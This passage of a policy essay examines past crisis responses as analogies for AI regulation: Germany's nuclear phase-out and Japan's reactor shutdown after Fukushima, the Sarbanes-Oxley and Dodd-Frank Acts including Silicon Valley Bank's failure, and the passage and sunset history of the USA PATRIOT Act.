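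Germany had no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis, but it already had a plan to close its reactors. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that limited each reactor's working life to about 32 years, which would have closed the last ones in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended those lives by an average of twelve years. Three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension, and she soon ordered the oldest reactors shut down. Before the end of March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. At the end of June parliament voted to keep eight reactors shut and close the other nine by 2022. The last three stayed open until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

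Merkel, who trained as a physicist, told parliament that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. Voters were ready to agree, and many remembered the fear that followed Chernobyl. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) traces the German anti-nuclear movement to the 1970s and notes that opposition to nuclear power was one of the Green party's founding causes. *Green governments* (2020), a study of politics in Baden-Württemberg, adds that Germany could give up the nuclear capacity because it trades a lot of electricity with its neighbours.

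After Fukushima, most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors and improved them. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail the industry. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and European regulators tested their reactors against extreme floods and earthquakes. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, and none of these countries had a recent exit law that a government could restore. But Switzerland, like Germany, decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, and South Korea later announced a phase-out and then put it on hold.

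### What the German closures cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices and renewable output. They then ran the model with and without the closures and attributed the difference to the policy.

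Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. In their published paper, Jarvis and his colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 working paper estimated about $12 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Journalists and campaigners often repeat these older figures, but they were preliminary, and the published cost estimate is lower.

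As a rough calculation, suppose a severe accident cost €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every 25 to 67 years. About ten reactors had closed by 2019, so they would have needed to average one severe accident per 250 to 670 reactor-years. The world's reactors had by then had two accidents on that scale in some 18,000 reactor-years, or about one per 9,000. An accident in a crowded part of Germany might cost much more, but even at ten times the cost, the closures would be justified only if accidents were somewhat more frequent than that.

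The best objection is that Jarvis and his colleagues compare the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running, but the 2002 law would have closed some of them in the same decade anyway. Part of the cost therefore comes from a policy that Germany had adopted nine years before Fukushima. After the accident, the government closed the older reactors earlier than planned and cancelled an extension that had been in force for only a few months.

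The number of deaths is also uncertain, because it depends on how dangerous each researcher thinks small amounts of soot are and on which power plants replaced the nuclear ones. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths, or fewer than 500 a year if spread over the period to 2023. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000. Both estimates are far above zero, though they differ by a factor of four.

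Supporters of the exit also argue that nuclear power is a bad investment. According to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024), wind and solar power are already cheaper, and gas plants, batteries and imports can cover the hours of low wind and sun. This is a reasonable case against building new reactors, but a much weaker one against running those Germany had already built.

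The nuclear exit was still popular in 2015, when a survey found 81% support. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The people killed by that pollution are the overlooked victims that opponents of regulation warn about.

### Japan's shutdown and the price of electricity

Japan went further than Germany at first. All of its reactors were offline by May 2012 and, apart from two that ran for a little over a year, none restarted until August 2015. Reactors had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of the economy.

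Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether higher electricity bills killed people by discouraging them from heating their homes. Between 2011 and 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on reactors, but by only about 15% in regions that had not. The economists used these differences to test this in 21 large cities.

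They first estimated that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of two months. Then they found that each hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with a mild hour. Finally, they found that higher electricity prices made cold deadlier, but only below freezing, where a 10% price rise increased deaths by a further 0.01% for each hour. They attributed 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities to higher prices, or 1,280 over four years. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths over the four years.

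Neidell and his colleagues compare the deaths they attribute to higher prices with the toll of the accident itself. They cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation, a total of 1,362. Their estimate of 1,280 deaths from higher prices is slightly lower, so their claim that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident depends on the national extrapolation. That extrapolation assumes that people elsewhere had similar winters and cut their heating by as much.

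The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because closing other reactors could not save anyone the Fukushima accident had already harmed. The deaths from higher prices should be compared with those in future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the 2019 working-paper version by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, said that stopping nuclear production had "caused more harm than good", a phrase the 2021 text leaves out. The 2021 paper also notes that world oil prices rose above $100 a barrel in 2012, so the shutdown did not cause all of the increase in bills.

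*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) argues that prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The government had also asked people to save power, with a target of 15% in the Tokyo region in the summer of 2011, and advised them to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka compared areas with different targets and estimated that the campaigns caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly on very hot days.

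If they are right, the price study greatly understates the harm. But their result is disputed. Other researchers found that heat-related deaths fell after the earthquake in the prefectures that had cut electricity use the most. There is fairly good evidence that the shutdown caused some deaths, but no reliable total.

Japan had a better reason than Germany to shut down its reactors temporarily, because its regulator had failed and people had no grounds to trust its assurances about the remaining plants. In 2012 the government moved regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and into a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which addressed the cause of the accident with stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis. Restarts under these rules were slow, and by the end of 2024 operators had brought back only fourteen of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident.

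### The five questions

| Question | Changes to how companies run reactors and report accidents | Decisions to close reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | Partly: the NRC's resident inspectors and the IAEA's guidelines | Yes in Germany, the 2002 law; no in Japan |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | Nine months for INPO, by the industry; five months for the conventions, by government experts | Three days for Germany's suspension and under four months for its law, by a government under electoral pressure |
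| Did it address the cause? | Yes: operators' mistakes in 1979, Soviet silence in 1986, weak regulation in 2011 | No in Germany; partly in Japan, while the new regulator wrote its rules |
| What did it cost? | Delays and higher costs for American plants, hard to separate from inflation and interest rates | €3 billion to €8 billion a year in Germany; in Japan, 3.1 trillion yen a year for fuel and an uncertain number of deaths |
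| What was left ten years later? | INPO, the conventions and most of the rules | Nearly all of the German exit; Japan had begun to reverse its shutdown |

On these figures, Germany's early closures were an overreaction. An elected parliament passed them by a large majority and most voters still approved years later, so they were not illiberal. Supporters of the exit law had spent decades building a party and had already passed the law once, so it was not drafted in a panic in 2011. Advocates of AI regulation recommend this kind of preparation.

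## Finance: the laws passed after Enron and after the 2008 crisis

Financial disasters rarely kill people directly, but they anger many people at once, and the United States has answered two of them this century with major laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 after the 2008 banking crisis. Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley say that legislators wrote it too fast and ignored the evidence. The main complaint about Dodd-Frank is that banks and their allies later weakened it, including a part that covered Silicon Valley Bank until 2018, five years before the bank failed.

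### How Sarbanes-Oxley passed

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising Enron than from checking its accounts. On 24 April 2002 the House of Representatives debated a bill to regulate auditors and passed it the same day, by 334 votes to 90. The bill left most of the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had been a lawyer for the accounting profession and had discussed his plans with it. The profession supported the House bill.

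The Senate, where Democrats had a majority of one, wanted a stricter bill, but it stalled. Members of the banking committee proposed 123 amendments, 77 of them from Phil Gramm, a Republican opponent. By early June the bill's opponents thought public pressure from Enron had faded, and the majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the summer.

On 26 June news broke that WorldCom had hidden about $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate began debate on 8 July, voted to cut it short, and passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. Ten days later the House approved the final version 423 to 3 and the Senate approved it 99 to 0. President Bush signed it on 30 July, less than five weeks after the WorldCom news. Without the WorldCom scandal, Congress would probably have passed either the milder House bill or nothing.

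The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to inspect auditors, who had mostly regulated themselves. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts and faced prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Companies had to assess their own financial controls every year and pay an auditor to check the assessment. The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, banned company loans to executives, and required everyone on a company's audit committee to be independent of its management.

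### Romano's charge of "quack corporate governance"

The best-known attack on the Act is Roberta Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Romano, a Yale law professor, objected to the rules on audit committees, consulting, executive loans and certification, but not to the new board. She thought Congress had taken those rules from old reform agendas without asking whether they worked.

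Romano relies on Kingdon's idea of the policy window, a moment when advocates can push through proposals they already had. As SEC chairman in 2000, Arthur Levitt tried to ban auditors from consulting for their clients, but the accounting firms' allies in Congress forced him to settle for much less. Two years later, Levitt and his former chief accountant were advising the Democrats who drafted the Senate bill. Romano's most extreme example of this opportunism is a different law, the campaign finance act of 2002, which had stalled before the Enron scandal and passed after it, although Enron's political donations had nothing to do with the company's collapse.

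She then compared the rules with the research available at the time. Of sixteen studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent, one gave inconsistent results, and she judged three of the other five unreliable. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee did help, but Congress only required companies to disclose whether they had one. Nineteen studies, the large majority of those she collected on consulting, did not support the idea that consulting made audits worse. In seventeen hearings and the floor debates, members of Congress cited only one study on any of the four rules, and it supported the consulting ban.

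Most legislators paid little attention to these rules. Only 28 senators mentioned any of the three rules other than the consulting ban, nearly always while listing the bill's contents. Television coverage made delay politically dangerous for legislators, with an election due in November. Between January and July 2002, the main evening news programmes ran 471 stories about corporate scandals, compared with 52 in the same months of 2001.

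Romano expected the rules to hurt small companies most. In an early survey, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue expected to pay outsiders about $2.9 million to meet the rules on financial controls, or at most 0.06% of revenue. Companies with revenue under $25 million expected to pay $222,200, or at least 0.9%. The figure for small companies is uncertain because only ten answered, but other surveys also found that small companies faced higher costs relative to revenue. Romano wanted the SEC to make the four rules optional, and Congress to require a later review of any law it passes in a crisis.

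### What ten years of evidence showed

Romano's account of how Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is convincing. Even Brown (2006), who defends the law in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that its drafting was uneven and that Congress skipped much of the usual scrutiny. But Brown thinks companies' governance improved, and attributes much of the anger at the law to law professors whose theories it contradicted. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also challenged Romano's view, which was by then the conventional one among academics.

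Her evidence has two other weaknesses. Most of the studies compared companies that had chosen different arrangements, and she acknowledges that such comparisons cannot establish cause. They are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a law that binds every company, including those that would never have volunteered. She also judges the rules mainly by their relevance to Enron, but the ban on executive loans had an obvious connection to WorldCom, which had lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, about $400 million.

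Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers on the Act's effects. They found that the Act had survived almost intact and that its direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, as Romano expected, but declined over time. In an SEC survey, the rules on financial controls cost companies an average of about $2.9 million a year before 2007, when regulators let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas, and about $2.3 million afterwards. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having an auditor check those controls.

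The benefits are harder to measure. Coates and Srinivasan report surveys in which executives and other informed people thought financial reporting had improved. The number of companies correcting past accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell by more than half. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies whose auditors checked their controls had fewer such corrections than exempt companies. This is encouraging, but the exempt companies were smaller and may have been worse run anyway.

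Research on the wider effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), such as whether it made companies too cautious, was inconclusive. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), a fair summary of the review, most of the disasters that critics predicted did not happen, but it is hard to show that the Act did more good than harm overall. It was probably worth having for large companies, but the first version was too demanding for small ones.

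### Dodd-Frank and the regulatory sine curve

Congress took longer to respond to the banking crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Obama administration published its plan for financial reform the following June, and the president signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. The final Senate vote was 60 to 39, mostly along party lines. The Act set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, restricted banks' trading with their own money, and brought many derivatives under regulation for the first time. It also required stricter supervision of every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets.

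Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed one important part of the reform, a consumer agency for financial products, in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, concludes that the reform passed because divisions within the finance industry made opposition ineffective. It also finds that legislative rules kept Congress from passing a more ambitious bill.

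Like Romano, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) notes in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that legislators have passed securities laws almost only after crashes, as far back as the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Some scholars conclude that such laws are bad because legislators write them in a panic. Coffee answers that Congress would not pass them in calmer times.

Coffee argues that banks are better organised than investors. Millions of investors each lose a little from weak rules, so few of them campaign for stronger ones, and each can hope that somebody else will. Political scientists call such investors a latent group. A few dozen banks have a great deal at stake and employ lobbyists all year round. After a crash, public anger gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the investors, and for a while they can outvote the banks. The public then loses interest while the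 lobbyists keep working, and regulation weakens. Coffee calls this rise and fall in strictness the "regulatory sine curve".

Romano wants Congress to revisit crisis laws once tempers have cooled. On Coffee's theory, the industry has the most influence then and the public is paying the least attention, so a sunset clause would often let the banks get the law repealed. Reformers should therefore pass the strongest law they can while the public is still angry, and make it hard to repeal.

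A crash does not always start the cycle. Romano notes that the stock market's record one-day fall in October 1987 produced little new regulation. No major corporate scandal accompanied it, and the congressional committees that oversaw different markets each protected their own territory. Sarbanes-Oxley kept its strength for at least a decade, so it fits the second half of Coffee's curve poorly. It may have lasted partly because the large accounting firms, which had fought the Act, came to earn fees from the checks it required.

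Dodd-Frank was more exposed to lobbying because Congress left nearly 400 rules for federal agencies to write. Three years later, the agencies had completed about two-fifths of them. Each draft gave banks another chance to argue for changes, with little news coverage. Romano's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces the law's costly implementation to its political origins. She and Coffee agree that implementation went badly but give different reasons.

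### From 50 billion to 250 billion dollars

Under the $50 billion rule, a banking group had to meet tougher standards for capital, which absorbs losses, and for liquidity, which is cash and assets it can sell quickly. It also had to plan for its own failure and undergo stress tests, in which regulators or the bank itself estimate its losses in an imagined recession.

Medium-sized banks objected that they were being punished for what much larger banks had done. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no danger to the financial system. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also thought the threshold was too low. By then, however, he had joined the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit.

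In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, with the support of two-thirds of the voting senators and a good number of Democrats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, the law fully exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from the tougher standards. The Federal Reserve could still apply most of those standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need. In 2019 the Fed exempted these larger banks from several of them, which it called "tailoring".

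SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, mostly with deposits from technology start-ups. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later, and the government protected all depositors at both banks.

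### Whether the higher threshold mattered

In April 2023 the Fed published its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, who had helped write Dodd-Frank at the Treasury. In its *Key Takeaways*, the Fed first blamed the bank's managers, who had ignored their own failed liquidity tests and removed protection against rising rates. It then blamed supervisors, who noticed the interest-rate problem in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but made no formal finding until November 2022. The Fed also blamed "tailoring", which had loosened the rules for banks of that size, and a change of attitude among its own leaders that had made supervisors less assertive. But it conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

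The Federal Reserve calculated that, under the old rules, SVB would have needed enough liquid assets to cover thirty days of heavy withdrawals, and would have been short by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. SVB would also have had to subtract losses on some of its bonds from its capital, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed. Its first stress test by the Fed, due in 2024, would have taken place in 2020.

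Defenders of the 2018 law reply that none of this would have saved the bank. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress calculated that paying out $142 billion in two days would have taken twice the liquid assets the old rule required. The Fed's figures give a similar answer, since a $14 billion shortfall at a bank holding 83% of the required amount implies a full requirement of about $80 billion. The old capital rule would also have missed most of the losses. SVB had lost about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its entire capital, and neither the old rule nor the new one counted those losses. The Fed's main stress scenarios in those years assumed very low interest rates, so they would not have tested the bank's real weakness.

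Other critics blame the people applying the rules for the failure. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that anyone could see from SVB's routine public reports that it was probably insolvent. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, asks whether the Fed's supervisors had been any tougher before 2017.

These are good arguments against the claim that the 2018 law caused the bank to fail, but they depend on SVB entering March 2023 with the same balance sheet. Under the old liquidity rule, the figures it had to publish would have shown it below the requirement for about a year before the run, giving managers and investors a reason to act while there was time. But the old rule would have applied in full only because SVB had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the Fed admits that the bank might have reduced that exposure to escape the rule.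 The higher threshold probably removed one decent chance of catching the problem early, but it probably was not decisive.

The Fed has since changed its view. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 tailoring rule, commissioned a second review from a consulting firm, Starling, and announced its first findings in September 2026 (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The review found that staff knew or should have known of SVB's problems by March 2022, but thought it safer for their careers to do nothing than to make a mistake. Bowman said tailoring did not cause the delays. Appel (2026) responded by arguing the opposite in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history.

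Bowman's finding covers only the supervisors' delay, not whether SVB should have held more capital and liquid assets, which was Barr's other complaint. The Fed has not released the full report, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Each vice chair's review has supported the policy he or she already favoured.

Regulation tightened briefly after 2023, then loosened again. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, and by September 2024 Barr was proposing an increase of about 9% for the very largest. The trade site CryptoSlate reports that the Fed's latest proposals would make large regional banks count losses like SVB's, raising their requirements by 3.1%, but that other changes would still leave their total capital 5.2% lower. Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision staff by about 30%.

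### Capture before and after the vote

In both cases the industry got more of what it wanted after the vote than before it. The accounting firms had helped to shape the House bill of April 2002, but after WorldCom they could no longer defend it. They kept only one concession in the final Act, which allowed up to two of the new board's five members to be accountants. Banks could not stop Dodd-Frank either, though car dealers won an exemption from the consumer bureau for the loans they arrange.

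The clearest case of later capture concerns swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. Dodd-Frank required banks to move their riskier swaps out of the part of the business that holds insured deposits. In 2013 the House passed a bill to undo most of this requirement. Emails obtained by the *New York Times* showed that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected recommendations from Citigroup. The Senate did not act on the bill, so in December 2014 supporters put its text into a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open.

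Not every later cut to these rules was regulatory capture. Congress had good evidence that small companies were paying too much under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the auditors who earned the fees gained nothing from the relief. The change to the banking threshold is a mixed case. Relief for a bank with $60 billion in assets was easy to defend on the merits, and many people without a stake supported it. The Fed's further decision to be lenient with banks of up to $250 billion was much harder to justify. One of those banks had a chief executive who had lobbied for relief, and it then tripled in size.

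### Elections after financial crises

Financial crises also change who gets elected. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to extremes*, collected the results of more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. They compared how people voted before and after systemic banking crises, ordinary recessions, and severe economic shocks that started outside the financial system.

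After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their combined share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 7% to about 9%. The far left made no comparable gain. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and there were more strikes, riots and demonstrations. None of this followed ordinary recessions or the other severe shocks. Most of the effects faded within about ten years.

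The economists can only guess at the reason. In *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary for general readers, they suggest that voters see a banking crisis as an inexcusable failure by people who then get rescued, but may see an oil shock as bad luck. The sample covers many elections but far fewer crises, many of which struck several countries at once in the 1930s and after 2008, so the average of 30% hides a lot of variation.

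The study is evidence that a disaster can damage liberal politics even when the law passed in response is liberal. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of disaster. If the blame and the bailout explain the pattern, an AI failure that wiped out savings while the government bailed out the company responsible would be a closer match than one that killed several hundred people.

### The five questions

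| Question | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Dodd-Frank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | Yes, largely Levitt's failed plans from the SEC | Partly: Warren's consumer agency, but Congress left much of the rest to later rules |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | Eight months after Enron and five weeks after WorldCom; Senate Democrats with Levitt's advice | Twenty-two months after Lehman failed; the Treasury and Congress, then the agencies, with banks lobbying throughout |
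| Did it address the cause? | Yes in regulating auditors; doubtful for audit committees | Mostly, through bank capital, mortgages and derivatives, though it left the two government-backed mortgage giants alone |
| What did it cost? | Millions of dollars a year for a large company and a heavy share of revenue for a small one, falling after 2007 | Large compliance costs, with no agreed total |
| What was left ten years later? | Almost everything, with relief for small companies | The consumer bureau and strict rules for the biggest banks; Congress had dropped most of the swaps rule and raised the threshold |

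Sarbanes-Oxley was sensible regulation, except that its rules for small companies were an overreaction, which regulators and Congress partly corrected. Dodd-Frank was also sensible, but regulatory capture later weakened parts of it. Neither law was illiberal. Romano's proposed review would have suited Sarbanes-Oxley, whose main fault was excessive cost, and Coffee's advice to lock in as much as possible would have suited Dodd-Frank. But legislators cannot easily tell during a crisis which kind of law they are writing.

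## Terrorist attacks and mass shootings

A deliberate attack has a culprit, and governments respond partly by taking powers over anyone who might carry out the next attack. They also respond fast. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns 26 days after a gunman attacked two mosques in 2019. The PATRIOT Act is the standard American example of an illiberal response, and New Zealand's ban is one of the better arguments for acting quickly.

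### How the PATRIOT Act passed

On the afternoon of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush told his attorney general, John Ashcroft, to make sure nothing like them could happen again. Ashcroft assigned the drafting of new legislation to an assistant attorney general, Viet Dinh, who asked prosecutors and agents across the country what powers they wanted. Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, counts fifty resulting proposals, most of which officials or legislators had put forward before. Many came from the anti-terrorism proposals of 1996, which followed the Oklahoma City bombing. These included broader use of roving wiretaps, which are court orders that follow a person from one phone to the next. Congress had refused to widen the wiretap laws in 1996, and Ashcroft, then a senator, had voted to kill one such amendment.

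The Senate passed a first set of measures on 13 September after about half an hour of debate. Senators had received the text half an hour before the debate. Ashcroft sent Congress his full draft on 19 September and wanted it passed within days. It would have suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to challenge their detention before a judge, and let the government hold foreign suspects indefinitely. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had learned of the package from television. He refused to advance it until the habeas corpus clause was removed. More than 150 organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to Gun Owners of America, signed an appeal for calm.

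In five weeks of argument, opponents made the law noticeably better than Ashcroft's draft. The final Act let the government hold a foreign suspect for seven days before bringing charges. Congress dropped a clause that would have let prosecutors use foreign governments' wiretaps against Americans, and it put an expiry date on many of the new surveillance powers.

The last stage was much worse. The House Judiciary Committee approved a compromise 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's and held the vote the same day. According to WNYC Studios, Senate leaders negotiated the bill with the White House and the Justice Department behind closed doors, and the full Senate Judiciary Committee never worked on it. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, asked senators to pass it without debate or amendment. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin objected and won a two-day delay, four hours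 of debate and votes on three amendments, all of which failed.

Letters containing anthrax then reached Congress and closed many of its offices. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 on 24 October, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, with Feingold opposed. Bush signed it on 26 October. Rudolph Giuliani, the mayor of New York during the attacks, later said that Congress had given the Act six weeks of intense scrutiny. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a law professor's reply, says that most House Democrats got the text only shortly before the vote. When asked years later whether Feingold had been right, Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and supported the bill, said, "In many ways, he perhaps was."

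### Whether the old proposals fitted the attack

Some provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act addressed failures that preceded the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA knew two of the hijackers might be in the United States and did not tell the FBI in time. The Act made it easier for police and intelligence officers to share what they learned from wiretaps and grand juries.

Other provisions had little to do with terrorism. One let police search a home in any kind of criminal case and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2013, federal judges reported about 11,000 requests for such warrants or extensions of them. Most were in drug cases, and 51 concerned terrorism.

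The most disputed provision was Section 215, on business records. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that before 2001, intelligence investigators could get a secret court order for the records of only four kinds of business: transport and communications carriers, hotels, storage firms and car-hire companies. They had to give specific facts showing that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended these orders to "any tangible things" held by anyone, and applicants only had to state that an investigation needed them.

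The Justice Department therefore had a proposal ready, as Senator Kefauver had in 1962, and much of it was meant for purposes that predated the attacks. Kefauver's proposal added a safeguard that happened to be useful, whereas the Justice Department's list consisted largely of powers that Congress had already rejected. The attacks did more to change the politics of those powers than to strengthen the case for them. Dinh's defence is that police had been asking for these tools for years, and that he chose only proposals that were necessary and constitutional and had little effect on civil liberties.

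### What happened to the sunset clauses

Congress included a sunset clause that would end sixteen sections of the Patriot Act on 31 December 2005. When the date came, some senators from both parties refused to renew the Act without changes, and Congress settled on a short extension. The Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win* quotes Bush's complaint that "the terrorist threat to America will not expire on that schedule".

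In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. It kept an expiry date for roving wiretaps, Section 215, and a "lone wolf" power, added in 2004, that allowed surveillance of foreign terrorist suspects with no known link to a group. It also tightened Section 215 slightly. Investigators now had to show reasonable grounds for thinking the records were relevant, and only three senior FBI officials could approve a request for library records.

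Congress then extended the three powers four times, to 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015, with hardly any changes. By 2015 officials had still never used the lone wolf power.

The debate changed in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of almost every phone call in the country. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it could not find one case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. On 1 June 2015 all three powers lapsed because the Senate could not agree. The next day Congress revived them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and left phone records with the phone companies, to be searched on request. The NSA abandoned this narrower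 programme in 2019. It had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

The second lapse has lasted much longer. In March 2020 the House passed a renewal with some reforms, but the Senate instead passed a 77-day extension without debate. According to the digital rights group EFF, the House left town without voting on the extension. The powers expired on 15 March. In May the Senate approved an amended renewal by 80 to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020), but the House dropped the bill after President Trump threatened a veto. Liu reports that Congress had still not revived the powers a year later. Investigators can still use them in cases that began before they expired.

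For their first twelve years, the sunset clauses forced Congress to hold votes, but most members did not know how the agencies were using the powers, and the agencies got nearly everything they asked for. The clauses made a real difference only after a leak in 2013 gave legislators something to argue about. John Coffee's worry about financial laws, that the best-organised interest wins once the public stops watching, fits the years before the leak. His advice to make crisis laws hard to repeal makes sense for rules that restrain an industry, since an expiry date helps the industry. It would have been bad advice here, because an expiry date on a power over citizens puts the burden of renewal on the government that wants to keep it.

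It also matters who has to renew a measure. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001. By law it ends after a year unless the president renews it, and since the president alone decides, successive presidents have renewed it for more than two decades. In 2008 Congress added a larger surveillance programme aimed at foreigners, with its own sunset clause, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

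Congress did resist some measures. In 2003 somebody leaked a Justice Department draft that would have expanded the Patriot Act, and the department never formally proposed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* reports that in July the House voted by a large majority to cut off money for delayed-notice searches. That measure never became law. The security agencies still grew for years, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

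### What Americans were willing to give up

Frightened voters may not have demanded the PATRIOT Act. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. Each question asked people to choose between a liberty and a security measure.

*Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (Michigan State University, 2002) reports that about 55% of respondents did not want the government to have broader powers if that meant weaker constitutional protections. Larger majorities opposed racial profiling (82%), warrantless searches of suspects (77%), and government monitoring of phone calls and email (66%). But majorities also favoured some restrictions: 54% supported a national identity card, 60% thought teachers should not criticise anti-terrorism policy in class, and 71% wanted to make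 it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation.

The survey began three weeks after Bush signed the Act, so it doesn't measure what people thought while Congress was voting. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators had no choice, because two-thirds of respondents opposed monitoring calls and email only weeks after 98 senators voted to make such monitoring easier.

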